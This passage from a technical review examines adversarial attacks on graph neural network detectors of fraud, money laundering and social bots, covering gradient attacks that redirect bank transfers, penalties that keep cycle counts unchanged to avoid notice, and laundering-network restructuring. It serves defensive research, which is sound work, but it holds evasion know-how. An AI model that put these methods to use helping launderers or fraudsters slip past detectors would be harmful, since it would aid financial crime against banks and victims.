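Frankart and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the two models combine neighbours. An attention network computes a weight for each neighbour from the representations of the two linked nodes, so a new neighbour can attract much more than an equal share. Suppose an account has five neighbours with an attention score of 0, and the attacker adds one with a score of 2. The network turns scores into weights by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. The new neighbour's weight is

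e² / (5 + e²) ≈ 0.60,

compared with 0.17 in a plain average of six neighbours. GraphSAGE doesn't compute such weights, and it typically uses a random sample of each node's neighbours. If it samples ten out of 100, it leaves out any particular forged link 90% of the time.

Sampling gives little protection to an account with few links, because the sample then includes nearly all of them, and tests on social networks suggest that this matters. *RoBCTRL* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only add links from bots they control and doesn't know how the detector works. On the Twitter dataset TwiBot-20, the attack cut a graph attention network's accuracy from 85.5% to 54.1% but GraphSAGE's only from 85.4% to 84.0%. Yang and colleagues also credit GraphSAGE's sampling for this result. But on the smaller Cresci-15 network, GraphSAGE's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 56.6%, which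 shows that sampling isn't a reliable defence.

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked graphs as well as clean ones, improved the Ethereum detectors that learn how to combine neighbours by up to 53.6%, but made those that sample neighbours worse. This may be because an attention network can learn to give forged links less weight, while a model with fixed link weights has fewer ways to adapt. GraphSAGE samples neighbours, so a defender using it may do better without adversarial training.

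Attacks computed on one Ethereum detector often failed on another. Frankart and colleagues take this as a reason to combine several models. Such a combination would need to be tested against attacks designed specifically for it.

### Several transfers between the same two accounts

Bank accounts often exchange many transfers, each with its own amount and time. A graph that keeps them as separate links is a multigraph. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) adapted gradient attacks to such graphs. In the paper's bank data, more than half of the linked sender-receiver pairs have several transfers, and these pairs account for over 91% of all transfers.

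An adjacency matrix of zeros and ones can't fully represent an attack on one of these transfers. Suppose account a sends three transfers to b, and the attacker redirects the second to c. The entry for a and b stays 1 because two transfers remain, so the matrix shows a new link from a to c but not the missing transfer to b. A matrix of counts would show the entry fall from three to two, but not the amount or time of the redirected transfer.

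Heijmans and colleagues use an incidence matrix instead. It has one row per account and one column per transfer, with −1 for the sender and +1 for the receiver. The attack changes only one column:

| Account | Transfer 1 | Transfer 2, before | Transfer 2, after | Transfer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| b | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

The attacker can change the receiver but not the sender, so every change affects an out-link of the sending account. To obtain gradients, the attack gives each transfer a probability of moving and spreads that probability over possible new receivers. If a transfer from a to b has a 40% chance of moving, split into 30% for c and 10% for d, its column in the incidence matrix contains −1 for a, 0.6 for b, 0.3 for c and 0.1 for d. The rest of the attack works like ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD).

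This search needs a value for every pair of a transfer and a possible receiver. One of the bank datasets has about 5.1 million transfers and 515,000 accounts, which makes 2.6 trillion pairs. Heijmans and colleagues therefore search in blocks, as PR-BCD does.

### The limit on short cycles

A bank might notice an attack from a sudden change in the number of short cycles. In a 2-cycle, two accounts pay each other. In a 3-cycle, money passes through three accounts and returns to the first. Both patterns are common in money laundering. Heijmans and colleagues add a penalty to the attack's loss:

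[(change in 2-cycles)² + (change in 3-cycles)²] / 2n,

where n is the number of accounts. Several transfers between the same accounts count roughly as one, so the penalty responds to the cycles themselves and not to how many transfers form them. It stops at length three because the matrix formula they use would also count walks that revisit an account in longer cycles.

The penalty discourages changes in the number of cycles but still allows them. It depends only on the totals, so an attack that breaks ten cycles and creates ten others of the same length incurs no penalty. In tests on artificial graphs, a small penalty greatly reduced the change in cycle counts but weakened the attack by less than one percentage point. Monitoring these two counts is therefore a poor defence on its own, though a bank could also monitor other statistics.

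### Results on simulated transfers

Heijmans and colleagues used only synthetic data. Their first tests used artificial graphs with 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 transfers. The model had to recognise 11 patterns, such as an account's membership in a cycle of a given length. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which is high when the model ranks true cases above false ones.

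| Model | PR-AUC, no attack | PR-AUC, 10% of transfers redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99% | 80% |
| Adversarial training | About 99% | About 88% |

Training against attacks on just 0.5% of the transfers gave most of the benefit. The losses varied greatly between patterns. The scores for cycles of length five and six fell below 60% without adversarial training. The number of transfers an account sent stayed easy to recognise because the attack never changes senders.

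The 19-point fall may overstate the model's weakness. Redirecting a transfer can break a real cycle, but the attack's formula still compares predictions with the original labels, so a prediction that correctly reflects the missing cycle would count as wrong.

The second set of tests, on simulated bank data from IBM, avoids this problem because the model classifies transfers, not accounts, as legitimate or illicit, and a redirected illicit transfer is still illicit. The attacker knows the model and can redirect illicit transfers among criminal accounts, but cannot change a transfer's amount or time or add new transfers. The budget is a percentage of the illicit transfers.

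Redirecting up to 5% of the links lowered PR-AUC by less than 5% of its original value, and budgets of up to 50% lowered it by as much as about a fifth. Random redirection did much less harm. After adversarial training, even an attack with a 50% budget did about as much damage as random redirection had done to the ordinary model. The training changed scores without an attack by at most 1.3 percentage points. The results also varied with the model and the data. For a second graph neural network, a 50% budget lowered PR-AUC by about 3% on one dataset and 24% on another.

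This threat model is stricter than most, but it still gives the attacker more control than one gang would have. It treats every account that sends or receives an illicit transfer as criminal, a total of 6,357 accounts in one test set. Separate gangs would have to cooperate to use all of them. The attack also doesn't require the money to reach its intended recipient, so some redirected transfers might not get the money where the criminals need it.

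Heijmans and colleagues also tested an attacker who can redirect any transfer to any account. Changing 10% of all transfers cut PR-AUC by 39% to 70%, and random changes alone cut it by 19% to 64%. In the smaller dataset with more crime, this budget allows more than 50 times as many changes as there are illicit transfers in the test set, so most of the damage comes from access that no launderer would have.

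Clark (2025), in *The Impact of Realistic Laundering Subgraph Perturbations*, studied a launderer who restructures their own network but keeps the source and destination of the money roughly the same. A program adds, merges or splits accounts at random, without using the detector's gradients. On the same kind of simulated IBM data, adding and splitting accounts together lowered one detector's F1 score from 73.3% to 56.5% and another's from 76.4% to 62.1%. Splitting accounts alone slightly improved the first detector's score.

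The lower scores don't necessarily mean the launderer is safer. The first detector found 71.4% of the laundering transfers before the restructuring and 42.7% afterwards, but the restructured network had 2.6 times as many laundering transfers, so the detector flagged about 55% more of them in total. If a single alert can start an investigation, the restructuring might make the launderer easier to catch. The extra accounts and transfers would also cost money, which the F1 score doesn't measure.

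### When the attacker owns the target

The table compares these threat models with RDGA, assuming that RDGA protects the out-links of the accounts under study.

| Study | What the model classifies | Links the attacker can change | Possible under RDGA? | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Gong | Accounts | Friendships of owned or compromised accounts | Only links into the target | Real graphs, mostly with artificial fraudsters |
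| Frankart and colleagues | Accounts | New transactions from owned accounts | Only links into the target | Real transactions |
| Heijmans and colleagues, bank tests | Transfers | Receivers of illicit transfers | No | Synthetic |
| Clark | Transfers | Links within the laundering network | No | Synthetic |
| Yang and colleagues | Accounts | Links from bots to targets | Yes | Real networks with some generated bots |

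RDGA fits the social-bot study best, because the attacker there sends links to the targets. In the payment studies, RDGA would forbid many or all of the changes that the attacker can most easily make. Hou and colleagues list making a payment among the deliberate actions that make out-links trustworthy. This is reasonable when the sender is an honest customer, but a launderer's payment is just as deliberate and may be meant to mislead the detector. The same applies to the fraud gangs that Choi and colleagues studied, which also want to hide their own nodes.

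For such targets, in-links from honest accounts are better evidence than out-links. Hooi and colleagues make the same assumption in their threat model for fake followers and reviews, because customers who pay for fake followers can't easily get honest ones.

*DGraph* (2022) reports that fraudsters and normal users in a real financial network have similar numbers of in-links, but that fraudsters average 0.75 out-links and normal users 1.73. A detector may therefore learn to rely on the number of out-links, which helps to identify fraudsters who aren't trying to evade detection. However, this number is easy to fake, since adding one out-link per fraudster would remove most of the difference. Timing might still expose them, because fraudsters created their out-links at shorter intervals than normal users with the same number of out-links.

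Reversing the weights isn't a complete solution, because attackers can sometimes get honest accounts to link to them. *Follow Spam Detection based on Cascaded Social Information* (2016) describes spammers who follow many users in the hope that some will follow back. In the earlier five-neighbour example, a fraudster had to follow 12 honest accounts to escape a detector that used biased bidirectional random walk (BBRW) message passing with β = 0.2. If the accounts follow back, three are enough, because each mutual link has a weight of 1.

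Bought followers also create in-links, so giving all in-links more weight makes these followers more influential. They help a fraudster only if the detector classifies the followers as honest, which is more likely for hijacked accounts than for newly created ones. A defender therefore needs to consider who sent each link as well as its direction.

Hooi and colleagues avoid choosing between the two directions by looking for groups with unusually many internal links. In the simplest version, they divide the number of links within a group by the number of accounts in it. Suppose 100 fake accounts each follow the same 20 customers. The group has 2,000 links and 120 accounts, so its score is 16.7. If every fake account also follows 50 popular users to look normal, the score stays at 16.7 because those links leave the group. But in an average over the accounts that each fake account follows, the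 customers' share would fall from 100% to 29%.

On a Twitter graph with 1.47 billion links, this approach found about 4,000 accounts that had 68% of all possible links to a group of about 4,300 others. Most of these 4,000 accounts had posted tweets showing that they used follower-buying services. The method isn't a graph neural network. It relies on a large group of accounts acting together, so it would probably miss a single fraudster who adds two or three transactions, as in the Ethereum attacks.
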